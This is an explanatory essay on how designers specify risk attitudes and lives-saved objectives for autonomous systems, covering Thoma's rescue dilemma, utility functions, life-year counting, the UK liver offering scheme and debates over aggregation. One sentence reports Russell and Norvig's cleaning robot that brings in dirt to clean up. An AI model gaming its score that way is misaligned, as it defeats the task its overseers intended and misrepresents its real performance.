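# Specifying risk attitudes and lives-saved objectives in autonomous decision systems

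## One life for certain or a chance of saving three

An autonomous decision system is a machine that chooses actions without a person approving each one. Some of these actions affect who lives, such as sending out rescue teams, ranking casualties for treatment, or steering a car past someone stumbling at the roadside. The outcomes are rarely certain, so the system works with probabilities and often has to choose between a small certain benefit and a gamble on a larger one. To specify its objective, designers must decide in advance which outcomes count as better and how far a good average makes up for the risk of a bad result. This work draws on decision theory (the study of choice under uncertainty), ethics and AI engineering.

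In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma (2022) describes an artificial rescue coordination centre that must send a team to one of two fatal accidents. At Accident 1, the team will save one person for certain. At Accident 2, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. Thoma stipulates that every life is equally valuable and that the two options do not differ in any other morally relevant way.

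### The expected number of lives saved

The expected number of lives saved is the sum of each possible number multiplied by its probability. For Accident 1, this is 1 × 1 = 1. For Accident 2, it is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5. The word "expected" is a little misleading, because a team that goes to Accident 2 saves either three people or none. The 1.5 is the average it would approach over many such calls.

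If the chance of success at Accident 2 is p, the expected number of lives saved there is 3p, which equals the one certain life when p is one third. Thoma also gives a variant just above this point, with a 34% chance of saving the three. The expected number at Accident 2 is then 3 × 0.34 = 1.02, still higher by 0.02 lives, but the chance of saving nobody has risen to 66%.

| Chance of saving three at Accident 2 | Expected lives saved there | Chance of saving nobody there | Higher expected number |
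|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 50% | Accident 2 |
| 34% | 1.02 | 66% | Accident 2 |
| one in three | 1 | two in three | equal |
| 30% | 0.9 | 70% | Accident 1 |

The average doesn't measure how spread out the outcomes are. A one-in-a-thousand chance of saving 1,500 people also saves 1.5 people on average, but it will almost certainly save nobody. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, make the same point with two bets on a fair coin. One wins 10 or loses 1, and the other wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Both have an expected value of 4.5, but hardly anyone would treat them as the same bet.

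### Three attitudes to risk

A risk-neutral chooser ranks options only by the expected number of lives saved. A risk-averse chooser will accept a lower expected number to reduce the spread of possible outcomes. A risk-seeking chooser prefers a gamble to saving its expected number for certain.

The rescue case distinguishes risk attitudes most clearly when the chance of saving the three people at Accident 2 is exactly one in three. Both choices then save one life on average, and only the spread of outcomes differs. A risk-neutral centre has no preference, a risk-averse one sends the team to Accident 1, and a risk-seeking one sends it to Accident 2.

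Away from that point, attitudes come in degrees, which can be described by the chance of success at which the chooser would switch. A centre that gambles only above 60% is risk averse, while one that gambles at 20% is risk seeking. A single choice in Thoma's original case may therefore not identify the chooser's attitude. Sending the team to Accident 1 when the alternative has a 50% chance of success shows risk aversion, because it gives up half an expected life for certainty. But sending it to Accident 2 is consistent with being risk neutral, risk seeking, or mildly risk averse with a switching point of 40%. Thoma conjectures, without survey evidence, that many people would go to Accident 1 if they had time to deliberate.

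### Objective functions and utility functions

An objective function scores each possible outcome, and the system chooses actions to get a high score. Engineers also call it an evaluation function, a performance measure or a merit function. It can be very simple, as in Thoma's example of a nutritional assistant whose only goal is to get as many calories as possible into its user. A self-driving car needs a more complex function, with terms for speed, fuel and avoiding harm, and weights for trading them off. For the rescue centre, the obvious candidate is one point per life saved, which scores the possible outcomes 0, 1 and 3. This function is linear in lives, meaning that each further life adds the same amount.

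A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and the chooser tries to maximise the expected value of that number. Utility need not rise in proportion to the number of lives saved. Suppose the centre's utility function gives 0 for saving nobody, 1 for saving one person and 1.8 for saving three. Accident 2 then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9, which is less than the 1 from Accident 1, so the centre chooses the certain rescue. Economists call this pattern decreasing marginal utility, meaning that each further unit adds less utility than the one before.

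The pattern makes good sense for money. Thoma's illustration is a choice between £100 for certain and a 50% chance of £300, the same proportions as in the rescue case. The first £100 may do more for someone than the next £200. The same reasoning is awkward when applied to the rescue, because in the example above the first person saved adds 1, while the second and third add only 0.4 each. Someone who insists that all lives count the same cannot give that as the reason for choosing Accident 1.

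A chooser who values every life saved equally may still prefer to save one for certain. This is called pure risk aversion. Whether expected utility theory allows it depends on what utility means. On what Thoma calls the substantive reading, utility measures how good an outcome is or how far it achieves a goal, so a chooser who maximises expected utility cannot be averse to risk in goodness itself. Many economists instead treat utility as whatever numbers represent a consistent chooser's preferences. On that reading, the 1.8 reflects only the chooser's dislike of the gamble and does not measure the worth of the third person. Several formulas can express one kind of risk aversion or the other, and the choice of formula can change which accident to attend.

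People also differ in whether they judge such options ex ante or ex post. Judging ex ante means looking at each person's chances before anyone knows the outcome. Sending the team to Accident 2 gives each of the three people there a 50% chance of rescue and the person at Accident 1 no chance. Judging ex post means looking at the outcomes that could result, so sending the team to Accident 2 saves either three people or nobody.

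### Why a system always has an attitude

It is hard to see how a designer could build a centre with no attitude to risk, because something has to determine where the team goes. If the centre tosses a fair coin to choose between the accidents, the expected number of lives saved is 1.25, and the chance of saving nobody is one in four. That is a compromise between the two options, with its own average and spread. If the centre makes no decision, either the team stays at base, which is worse than both options, or a human dispatcher takes over, who also has an attitude to risk.

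Leaving probabilities out of the software does not remove its attitude to risk either. The rule "go wherever a rescue is certain" sends the team to Accident 1 even when the chance of saving three at Accident 2 is 99%, which is about as risk averse as a rule can be. The rule "go wherever the team could save most people" sends it to Accident 2 even when that chance is 1%. The university lecture slides *Rational Decisions* similarly note that a lookup table for perfect noughts and crosses can match expected-utility maximisation without representing any utilities or probabilities. A system's attitude to risk is likewise a matter of which options it picks, even if no line of code represents that attitude.

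Values and probabilities alone don't determine a choice. Clatterbuck and her co-authors describe two diners, Nate and Kate, who both value a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as a mediocre one. They agree that they have a 50% chance of a table at the first and are sure of one at the second. Nate tries for the fashionable restaurant, while Kate books the mediocre one. An assistant acting for either of them would also need to know that person's attitude to risk. Even if Kate's choice means that she values reliability for its own sake, and so never shared Nate's values, whoever writes her utility function still has to include that attitude. Clatterbuck and her colleagues conclude that risk attitudes are an "ineliminable" part of describing how any agent decides.

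*An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) describes a test in which OpenAI models had to choose among options with equal expected values. A risk-neutral chooser should be indifferent among such options. The models worked out that the expected values were equal, then chose the risk-free option every time, though nobody had told them to break ties in favor of safety.

The risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Alignment of AI Systems' Risk Attitudes, and Four Real-Life Examples*, writes that AI decisions under uncertainty "reflect a risk attitude one way or the other". She adds that there is no "right" risk attitude, and that the system's may not suit the people who rely on it. This can happen when the analyst who builds the system doesn't know who will use it, when the system advises a group whose members disagree, or when its recommendations come from decisions that other people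 made in other circumstances.

### The default in standard AI design

Most designers never choose a risk attitude, because the usual design method already includes one. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, define an ideal rational agent as one that takes whatever action it expects to maximise its performance measure, given what it has perceived and what it already knows. This definition, which is almost unchanged in the fourth edition that Thoma quotes, does not mention risk.

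If the score is linear in lives saved, however, maximising its expectation makes the system risk neutral about lives. Suppose the score is a + bN, where N is the number of people saved and b is positive. The expected score is then a plus b times the expected value of N, so the option with the highest expected number of lives saved always has the highest expected score. With ten points per life, Accident 1 has an expected score of 10 and Accident 2 has 15; in the 34% variant, Accident 2 still scores higher, at 10.2. In a shorter article on the same case, Thoma writes that designers implement risk neutrality by specifying a function that assigns values to outcomes and then building or training the agent to maximise its expectation.

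Using a measure that is linear in lives saved matters as much as maximising its expected value. Suppose a manager scores the centre on the share of call-outs that save at least one person. Accident 1 scores 1 and Accident 2 scores 0.5, so the centre will go to Accident 1 whenever there is any doubt about saving someone at Accident 2. The manager has specified extreme caution about numbers of lives, probably without meaning to. Russell and Norvig warn in a footnote that "you often get what you ask for". Their example is a cleaning robot, scored on the dirt it collects, that brings in more dirt each morning to clean up.

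A system of this kind is risk-neutral about its score even when the score is not linear in lives saved. *R2L* (2025), a paper on making reinforcement learning more reliable, calls this approach risk-neutral control. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, and a risk-neutral system maximises the expected total of those rewards and ignores their spread. The paper warns that the resulting behaviour can do well on average and still be highly unreliable.

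Something close to the same default has appeared in language models, even though nobody wrote them an objective for lives. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered models a choice between a sure amount and a 50/50 gamble, and varied the sure amount to find where each model switched. In one medical scenario, one drug gave patients 8.5 more years of life on average, while another gave half of them 15 years and the other half 2, which also averages 8.5. Most of the recent models were close to risk neutral across the realistic scenarios, largely because they tried to maximise the stated quantity. Claude Opus 5 was the exception, and was strongly risk averse in six of them. Even among the others, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash grew more cautious on plain money gambles as the stakes rose from $10 to $10 million.

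Developers can also deliberately give a system a particular risk attitude. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained language models to have a chosen degree of risk aversion over resources. This risk aversion carried over more weakly to choices about lives saved than to choices about computing time.

### What a specifier has to settle

Whoever writes the objective for the rescue centre can accept the default or replace it, and either way answers a series of questions.

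1. What should the centre count? Thoma's case counts lives, but a real centre could count years of life, or injuries as well as deaths.
2. Should the total decide? Some people deny that a larger number saved is a reason to leave the one person at Accident 1.
3. If the centre is not to be risk neutral, which formula should express its attitude, and how strong should the aversion be?
4. Should it try to give people equal chances of rescue, or to avoid outcomes in which many die at once? One concern is ex ante and the other ex post, and they can pull apart.
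5. Is the specifier judging one call-out or a policy for thousands of them? Thoma argues that the answer changes which attitude is reasonable.
6. Whose attitude should the centre follow: the dispatcher's, the designer's, the regulator's, or that of the people waiting for help?
7. How should the attitude work inside a planner, when the team that leaves now will not be free for the next call?
8. What have law and existing practice already settled? Ambulance services have triage rules, and cars share the road with people who never agreed to the risk.
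9. How can anyone check that the finished system has the attitude its designers intended?

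## Deciding what the system counts

Thoma's rescue case uses lives as the unit, but designers of a real system could choose several others. Their choice can change which accident the team is sent to, even if the attitude to risk stays the same.

| Unit | What raises the score | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors | Each person alive after the rescue | How long they go on living, and in what health |
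| Deaths | Each death avoided | The same, and injuries that don't kill |
| Survivors at a fixed date | Each person still alive then | Everything after the date, and any shorter extension of life |
| Life-years | Each extra year lived | Health, and how many people share the years |
| Quality-adjusted life-years | Each extra year, multiplied by a weight for health | How many people share the years |

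The weight in the last row runs from 1 for full health to 0 for a state no better than death, so ten years at 0.7 count as seven years in full health. Survival to a fixed point, such as discharge from hospital, is a common objective in triage.

### Counting the saved or the dead

Some people object that a score for lives saved leaves out the people left to die. If N people are at risk and the team saves S of them, then N − S die, and the number saved minus the number lost is S − (N − S) = 2S − N.

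In the rescue case, four people are at risk. Going to Accident 1 saves one and loses three, so lives saved minus lives lost is −2. Going to Accident 2 gives either 3 − 1 = 2 or 0 − 4 = −4, for an average of −1. Accident 2 is therefore the better choice by this measure, as it is by expected survivors (1.5 against 1) and expected deaths (2.5 against 3). If S of the N people at risk are saved, the score is 2S − N, which is linear in S, so a risk-neutral centre makes the same choice whichever of the three measures it uses.

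This only works if N covers the same people for both options. If the centre scores only the accident it attends, Accident 1 scores 1, with one person saved and none lost. Accident 2 averages 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 3 = 0, so the ranking reverses. This mistake is easy to make when records cover only the calls a team attended.

The equivalence also fails once the function is curved, for example by taking a square root.

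| Score | Accident 1 | Accident 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of survivors among the four | 1 | 0.87 | Accident 1 |
| Minus the square root of deaths among the four | −1.73 | −1.5 | Accident 2 |
| Square root of everyone alive in the district, including 100 people never at risk | 10.05 | 10.07 | Accident 2 |

Each row uses the same curve with a different zero, or reference point. When the centre counts survivors, zero means that all four die, and the curve makes the second and third rescues worth less than the first. When it counts deaths, zero means that all four live. The first death then lowers the value by 1 and the fourth by only 0.27, so the centre prefers to risk four deaths for a chance that only one person dies. In the district count, the outcomes lie between 100 and 103, where the curve is almost straight, so the centre is close to risk neutral.

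People's choices can also shift when they are asked about deaths instead of survivors. In a system, the shift comes from the arithmetic, and designers can control it by specifying the zero point of the utility curve as well as its shape.

### How far ahead to look

Now suppose the person at Accident 1 is 20 years old and would live another 60 years if rescued. The three people at Accident 2 are 80 and would each live another eight years if rescued. The chance of saving them is still 50%. Treating these lifespans as exact gives the following scores.

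| What the centre counts | Accident 1 | Accident 2 | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors | 1 | 1.5 | Accident 2 |
| Survivors alive after 5 years | 1 | 1.5 | Accident 2 |
| Survivors alive after 10 years | 1 | 0 | Accident 1 |
| Life-years within 5 years | 5 | 7.5 | Accident 2 |
| All life-years | 60 | 12 | Accident 1 |

Every row is risk neutral, yet the better choice is Accident 2 in three rows and Accident 1 in two. Someone who saw the team leave for Accident 1 might mistake the centre's counting of years for risk aversion.

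The time horizon, the period over which the system counts benefits, matters as much as the unit. Accident 2 scores at most 12 life-years, however long the horizon, while Accident 1 gains one for each year added to the horizon. A system that nominally counts life-years will therefore choose the three 80-year-olds if its horizon is shorter than 12 years, and switch to Accident 1 if it is longer.

### The UK liver offering scheme

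The UK's National Health Service considered three goals for its system of allocating donated livers, according to the patient charity British Liver Trust. Allocating by need gives the liver to the sickest patient, who might not live long afterwards. Allocating by utility gives it to the patient who would live longest with it, which leaves sicker patients more likely to die waiting. Allocating by benefit gives it to the patient whose life it would extend the most.

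A working group set up in 2013 had to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from registration. Counting from registration matters because a measure that starts at the operation leaves out everyone who dies waiting. According to *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*, simulations showed that allocating by benefit would reduce deaths on the list and maximise life-years across the population. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the scheme, introduced allocation by benefit in March 2018 for livers from donors declared dead by brain-stem criteria, about half of all donor livers.

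NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) sets out the calculation. Super-urgent patients and some other groups come first. If none of them takes the liver, the computer picks one of two lists at random. There is a 10% chance that it picks patients with less common conditions, whom it ranks by waiting time. Otherwise it picks patients with chronic liver disease or liver cancer and ranks them by their Transplant Benefit Score:

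Transplant Benefit Score = expected survival with this liver − expected survival without a transplant

The models use 16 facts about the patient, including age, blood tests and tumour size, and six about the donor. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

Both predictions stop at five years. The British Liver Trust describes the score as a difference in the chance of being alive at that point, but published scores are in days and are consistent with a count of expected days alive within the five years. A patient who dies after four and a half years adds about 1,640 days to the day count but isn't counted as a five-year survivor.

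The five-year limit can change who gets a liver. In a hypothetical case, a 30-year-old would live three years without a transplant and 40 with one, a gain of 37 years. A 65-year-old would live one year without and 15 with, a gain of 14. If only the first five years count, the younger patient gains two years and the older one gains four, so the older patient gets the liver.

The real gap is of a similar size. Modelling based on 1,808 patients assessed in Edinburgh gave these medians:

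| Age | Days without a transplant | Days with a transplant | Transplant Benefit Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–49 | 861 | 1,573 | 706 |
| 60 and over | 263 | 1,599 | 1,317 |

The two age groups had the same median on the UK's standard measure of disease severity. Almost all of the gap in scores comes from predicted survival without a transplant, and the five-year limit excludes the later years that might have offset it. The modellers also warned that biases in the waiting-list data could make the predictions inaccurate, so a longer limit might not fully correct the scores.

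Narayanan, Wang and colleagues report in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that a patient group objected to the five-year limit in 2015, three years before the launch. The developers had chosen it because they had data for only that period. About 85% of patients survive five years after a transplant, so expected survival with a transplant, counted up to that limit, is close to 4.5 years for most groups. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the score mostly measures need, although its designers meant it to measure benefit.

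People with liver cancer had a different problem, because the scheme used separate models for patients with and without cancer, built from different data. If a patient's record changed only from no cancer to cancer, predicted survival without a transplant could rise, which lowers the score. In its first three years, excluding a suspension during the Covid-19 pandemic, the scheme rarely allocated livers to cancer patients by score. A committee paper, NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, shows that the scheme's monitors had raised concerns about offers to these patients. Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023) published the criticism in *The Lancet*, in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*.

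Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues (2023) replied in the same journal with *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*. According to a reader's comment on the Narayanan essay, they argue that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer comes back. That could justify a lower priority for some of them, but not a model in which cancer lengthens life. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* records that the service updated the models' estimates in October 2022 and, in May 2023, stopped counting whether a patient without cancer was in hospital.

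The age gap became widely known in November 2023, when the *Financial Times* reported that Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient, had discovered by accident that a score would decide her place in the queue. The liver specialist Palak Trivedi told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in three years, and another 285 by other routes.

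Those figures refute the claim that it was impossible, but they don't show that younger patients had an equal chance. Younger patients waited 156 days longer on average than patients over 60, according to a BBC report relayed by TechInformed. The service said, in agediscrimination.info's paraphrase, that it makes tough choices to save as many lives as possible. This is a reasonable defence if what matters is deaths on the list, since patients who can safely wait should then wait. But the score gives no weight to the waiting itself. One patient who waited over three years said "I wasn't living; I was existing" in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response from seven patient organisations.

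The evidence that the scheme saves lives is also weaker than it first looked. Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, found that deaths on the waiting list fell in the first two years, with no harm to survival after transplant. In the ninety-month review, the share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list ranged from 6% to 12% depending on the year, compared with 10% to 11% before the scheme. The later years include the pandemic, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. Narayanan and his colleagues suspect that any gain came from sharing livers nationally and assessing need better.

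A formal review in 2025 recommended a redesign. *NLOS*, a response to the draft by the patient charity PSC Support, reports that the new score should be based on need, include quality of life, and not use age as an unadjusted variable. The draft also recommended an appeals process and a tool for calculating scores. The seven organisations had asked for more emphasis on years gained after the five-year limit, but a score based on need would largely stop counting years gained.

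In the *Medical Director Bulletin* for December 2025 and January 2026, Manas (2025) announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe is apparently the person who co-wrote the *Lancet* critique. The existing score was still in the policy that took effect in October 2025, and *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2026) describes it as the one in use.

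### Years left and years already lived

The case for counting life-years is that a rescue only postpones death, so it gives people more time. Counting survivors values eight more years and 60 more years equally. Counting life-years is also impartial in one sense, because a year has the same value whoever lives it, and age matters only as a predictor of how many years are left.

Critics reply that this still discriminates by age in practice. An 80-year-old who dies today loses all the life they had left, just as a 20-year-old does. Life expectancy is also shorter for people who are chronically ill, disabled or poor, so a system that counts life-years gives them less priority because of disadvantages they already have. Governments have faced this objection when valuing safety rules. Hammitt and Treich (2021) note in *Fatality Risk Regulation* that values that differ by age or income have drawn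 sharp public criticism, and that agencies commonly use one value for everybody.

Quality weights make the problem worse. If two people each have 40 years left and one has a permanent disability weighted at 0.8, rescuing that person scores 32 instead of 40. Designers could give every rescued person's years full weight, but then a treatment that also cured the disability would score no higher than one that didn't. Quality weights can also help patients whose treatment would improve their lives without extending them. If a patient would live five years with or without a transplant, but the transplant would raise their quality weight from 0.4 to 0.9, they would gain 2.5 quality-adjusted years and no life-years.

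The fair-innings view offers another reason to favour the young. On this view, everyone should have the chance of a reasonable span of life, say 70 years, and people who haven't had it have a stronger claim to rescue. Fair innings is based on years already lived and a life-year count on years left, so they can rank the same people differently. If a 20-year-old would live five more years and a 60-year-old would live 25, counting life-years favours the 60-year-old, while fair innings favours the 20-year-old. Between two 80-year-olds with four and 12 years left, only the life-year count gives a reason to favour the one with 12.

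A less abrupt version, which economists call prioritarianism, gives extra weight to gains for people who are worse off. Hammitt and Treich find that prioritarianism gives more weight to the young, relative to the old, than adding up wellbeing does. For example, a designer could score each person by the square root of their total lifespan. Saving the 20-year-old then adds √80 − √20 = 4.47, while the gamble on the three 80-year-olds adds 0.5 × 3 × (√88 − √80) = 0.65. The ratio in favor of the 20-year-old rises from five to one in plain life-years to nearly seven to one.

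Defenders of such rules point out that everyone who lives long enough passes through every age, so a rule that favours the young can treat people equally over a lifetime. This argument is weaker for people who are already old when the rule begins, because they never had priority when they were young. Any cut-off is also arbitrary, since little separates a person of 69 from one of 71. Years lived are a crude measure of how much life someone has had, because a 60-year-old may have been seriously ill for 30 years.

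## Whether the total should decide

Whether the score counts survivors, life-years or quality-adjusted years, the centre adds them up across people and compares the totals. Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, denied that such a total gives a rescuer any reason to choose one group over another.

Taurek imagines owning a supply of a life-saving drug. One man, David, needs all of it to survive, while five other people each need only a fifth of it. Most people would save the five. If Taurek had no special tie to any of them, he would flip a coin, which gives each of the six a 50% chance of surviving. He would do the same for fifty people against one.

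Taurek's reason is that losses to different people don't combine into a bigger loss for anyone. Each of the five stands to lose his life, and so does David, but nobody stands to lose five lives. Likewise, fifty people's minor headaches don't add up to a migraine for anyone. If a fire threatened six objects that Taurek valued equally, five in one room and one in another, he would save the five because together they are worth more to him. With people, he thinks instead of what each of them will lose.

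Taurek also argues that if David owned the drug, he could take it without wronging the other five. Taurek infers that anyone else who holds the drug may also put David first, so nobody has a duty to save the five.

### Replies to Taurek

Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, answers that David's permission to save himself doesn't extend to other people. Most of us think a man may keep his own arm even if giving it up would save a stranger's life. It doesn't follow that a bystander, who loses nothing either way, may save the man's arm and let the stranger die. Taurek accepts that the bystander may do this, which makes his argument much less plausible.

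Parfit also defends the idea of a sum. A person can sensibly judge that fifty headaches spread over a lifetime would be worse than one migraine, even though they never all hurt at once. If that sum makes sense, so does the sum of fifty people's headaches. This is a good answer to Taurek's complaint that he can't understand such sums, but a weaker argument that sums should decide, because someone who puts up with headaches to avoid a migraine gets the benefit himself, while David gets nothing from the survival of the five. To argue that sums should decide, Parfit relies on equality: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

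The philosopher Frances Kamm offers an argument that does not involve adding up deaths. Suppose Ann is alone in one place, and Bob and Carl are together in another. It is worse if Bob and Carl both die than if only Bob dies, because it is worse for Carl and better for nobody. Bob's death is as bad as Ann's. So it is worse if Bob and Carl die than if Ann dies. Taurek can reject this argument by holding that outcomes can only be worse for particular people, not worse overall.

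That escape is hard to write into an objective function. Taurek would toss a coin to choose between saving Ann and saving Bob, and also between saving Ann and saving both Bob and Carl. If a coin toss means that the options score equally, saving Bob scores the same as saving Ann, and so does saving Bob and Carl. Saving Bob alone would then score the same as saving both men, which is absurd. A designer who agrees with Taurek therefore has to add the coin toss as a separate procedure, because no score for outcomes can produce it. Cohen (2014), in *Don't Count on Taurek*, argues that the view also leads to inconsistent choices.

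T. M. Scanlon's contractualism raises a different worry about numbers. It holds that an act is right only if it follows a principle that no individual could reasonably reject. Objections have to come from individuals, so nobody can object on behalf of a total. This makes it hard to explain why a rescuer should save five people rather than one.

Scanlon, drawing on Kamm, answers that numbers break ties. With one person on each side, the claims balance. If a second person joins one side and the rescuer still tosses a coin, that person can complain that their life has made no difference to the decision. Michael Otsuka objected that the newcomer's claim alone only ties with the claim of the person on the other side. It tips the balance only when combined with the claim of the other person on their side, so the complaint belongs to the pair. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, accepts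 that the tie-breaking argument has defects but still finds it highly plausible that two equal claims should beat one, an intuition most people probably share.

### Adding up only the claims that are large enough

Alex Voorhoeve's theory of limited aggregation lets a rescuer add up some claims but not others. As Francis (2024) explains in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, each person has a claim as strong as the harm they would suffer. The rescuer discards any claim that is too weak compared with the strongest individual claim on the other side, then adds up the remaining claims and chooses the side with the larger total.

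Under this rule, five deaths outweigh one, and enough lost limbs can outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can. An ordinary weighted score lets enough minor harms outweigh a death. If a centre gives one point for saving a life and 0.0001 for preventing a sprained ankle, preventing 10,001 sprained ankles scores higher than saving a life.

Limited aggregation can produce preferences that run in a circle. Enough headaches might outweigh some broken fingers, enough broken fingers might outweigh some lost arms, and enough lost arms might outweigh a death, but the death outweighs any number of headaches. No single score can rank those options, so a designer would have to program the relevance test separately, and someone would have to decide where the cut-off falls.

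### A certain rescue against three half chances

All these arguments began with rescues that were sure to work. In the rescue case, the lone victim stands to lose a sure rescue, while each of the three stands to lose a 50% chance of rescue. If a claim's strength is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability, the lone victim has a claim of 1 and each of the others has a claim of 0.5.

A centre that satisfies the strongest individual claim therefore goes to Accident 1. It isn't risk averse, because its rule ignores how widely the outcomes are spread. Limited aggregation favours the other accident, because half a claim to life isn't trivial compared with a whole one. All three half-claims therefore count, and their total of 1.5 exceeds 1.

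Thoma sets this issue aside by stipulating that the options are otherwise morally equal, and notes that the centre can't equalise people's chances unless it can randomise. The stipulation is reasonable in an argument about risk, but a designer can't assume that real dispatchers see the options that way. If a survey found that most dispatchers would go to Accident 1, the reason might be that they dislike the gamble or that they think the lone victim has the strongest claim.

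Changing the case separates these explanations. In the table below, the square root of the number of survivors stands in for a risk-averse score.

| Case | Strongest individual claim | Square root of survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Original: one for certain, or a 50% chance of saving all three | Accident 1 (1 against 0.5) | Accident 1 (1 against 0.87) |
| The three at Accident 2 each have a separate 50% chance | Accident 1 (1 against 0.5) | Accident 2 (1 against 1.12) |
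| Ten people at Accident 2, with a 50% chance of saving all of them | Accident 1 (1 against 0.5) | Accident 2 (1 against 1.58) |
| Three people at a single accident: save one at random, or take a 50% chance of saving all three | The gamble (33% against 50% for each person) | The certain rescue (1 against 0.87) |

Suppose the dispatchers were thinking about the lone victim's claim, but the designer read their answers as risk aversion and adjusted the score to match. In the last row, the centre would then save one of three people at random, although gambling would give each of them a better chance. If the designer made the opposite mistake, the centre would leave the ten people in the third row to die because none of them has more than half a claim, even though the dispatchers would have gone to help them.

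### Justifying a risk to each person

Contractualists disagree about how to measure a person's objection to a principle when nobody knows who will come to harm. Scanlon originally judged objections ex post, by the outcomes a principle leads to. *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015) defends the ex ante view, which judges them by each person's prospects.

Rüger explains the difference with one of Frick's examples. A virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a permanently paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, so about a thousand would die. If every child gets the second vaccine, at least one will almost certainly die of the virus. On the ex post view, that child's complaint is stronger than any complaint about a paralysed leg, so the view favours the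 first vaccine.

Frick asks what we would choose for a single child. If full health is worth 10, death 0 and life with a paralysed leg 8, the risky vaccine is worth 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 to the child and the other is worth 8. Anyone who cared only about that child would pick the risky one. The same is true for every child, so a doctor could truthfully tell each of them that the risky vaccine was in their interest. Rüger calls the argument "very seductive", although he rejects it. Scanlon has since changed his position and credits an early version of Frick's paper.

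The ex post view also has trouble with everyday risks. As Francis points out, driving someone with a broken finger to hospital puts pedestrians at a tiny risk of death, and over enough journeys somebody will die. James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, describes the resulting dilemma. If contractualists allow ex post objections, they can hardly justify most public policy, but if they look only at expected outcomes, it is unclear how their advice differs from cost-benefit analysis. Fried (2011), in *Can Contractualism Save Us from Aggregation?*, thinks any workable rule for ordinary risky conduct must accept the trade-offs between numbers of people that contractualists set out to reject.

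Rüger's main objection to Frick is that his view makes a vaccine's permissibility depend on whether doctors know which children it will fail. Suppose a third vaccine works perfectly for 999,000 children but is sure to fail for a thousand who have a particular gene. If doctors know which children these are, Frick's view rules the vaccine out in favour of the one that paralyses a leg, because a thousand identifiable children would have a complaint against certain death. Now suppose a computer fault erases the names before the doctors can tell anyone. Each child again has a 99.9% chance of surviving, so the vaccine becomes permissible, although the same thousand children will die.

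This should worry anyone building an automated system, because what such a system knows about people depends on its sensors and databases. Under Frick's rule, its priorities could change when someone connects or disconnects a file of medical records. Frick partly answers this with a case in which doctors could identify the children with an expensive test. He argues that they may go ahead without it because there are justifiable limits on what they should spend to find out. This suggests that a system may treat people as interchangeable only if finding out more would cost too much. Designers couldn't justify leaving out a cheap test on the grounds that its result would be inconvenient.

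Even when the ignorance is genuine, Rüger thinks the ex ante view goes wrong. In his example, a villain holds 26 hostages in closed boxes. You must let him either kill the person in one particular box or slightly but permanently disfigure the other 25. If disfigurement lowers the value of a life from 10 to 9.5, each hostage's prospects are worth about 9.62 if you let the one die and 9.52 if you don't. On the ex ante view, you should therefore let the one die, but if the boxes were transparent, you should save that person. Rüger regards this as the kind of adding up that contractualists wanted to avoid. A defender can correctly reply that every hostage would have asked for it beforehand, but this seems less persuasive to the person who dies than to the 25 who survive.

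*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view can't explain why society owes compensation to the victims of useful but risky practices.

### Identified and statistical lives

The dispute is sharper when the choice is between saving a known person and saving people nobody can yet identify. In another of Frick's examples, a miner called Jones will die unless his employer pays for a costly rescue. The same money could make the mine safer, cutting the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of 100 other miners. That would save two lives on average. On Frick's view, Jones comes first, because he is certain to die without the rescue, while the safety work would reduce each of the other miners' risk of death by only two percentage points.

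Health services have faced a similar choice over HIV drugs. Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler asked whether there are moral grounds for favouring treatment of people who already have AIDS if prevention would save more lives. Frick takes up their question in *Treatment versus prevention in the fight against HIV/AIDS*. Macklin and Cowan (2012), in *Given Resource Constraints, It Would Be Unethical To Divert Antiretroviral Drugs*, argue against moving drugs from patients to prevention. A rescue centre faces the same problem when it considers holding back its last team for people who haven't called yet.

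An ex post contractualist need not abandon Jones just because two deaths are worse than one. Rüger points out that two is only the average number of miners who would die for lack of the safety work. The chance that at least two would die is about 60%, and an ex post view can take that probability into account. The example therefore does less damage to the ex post view than Frick supposes.

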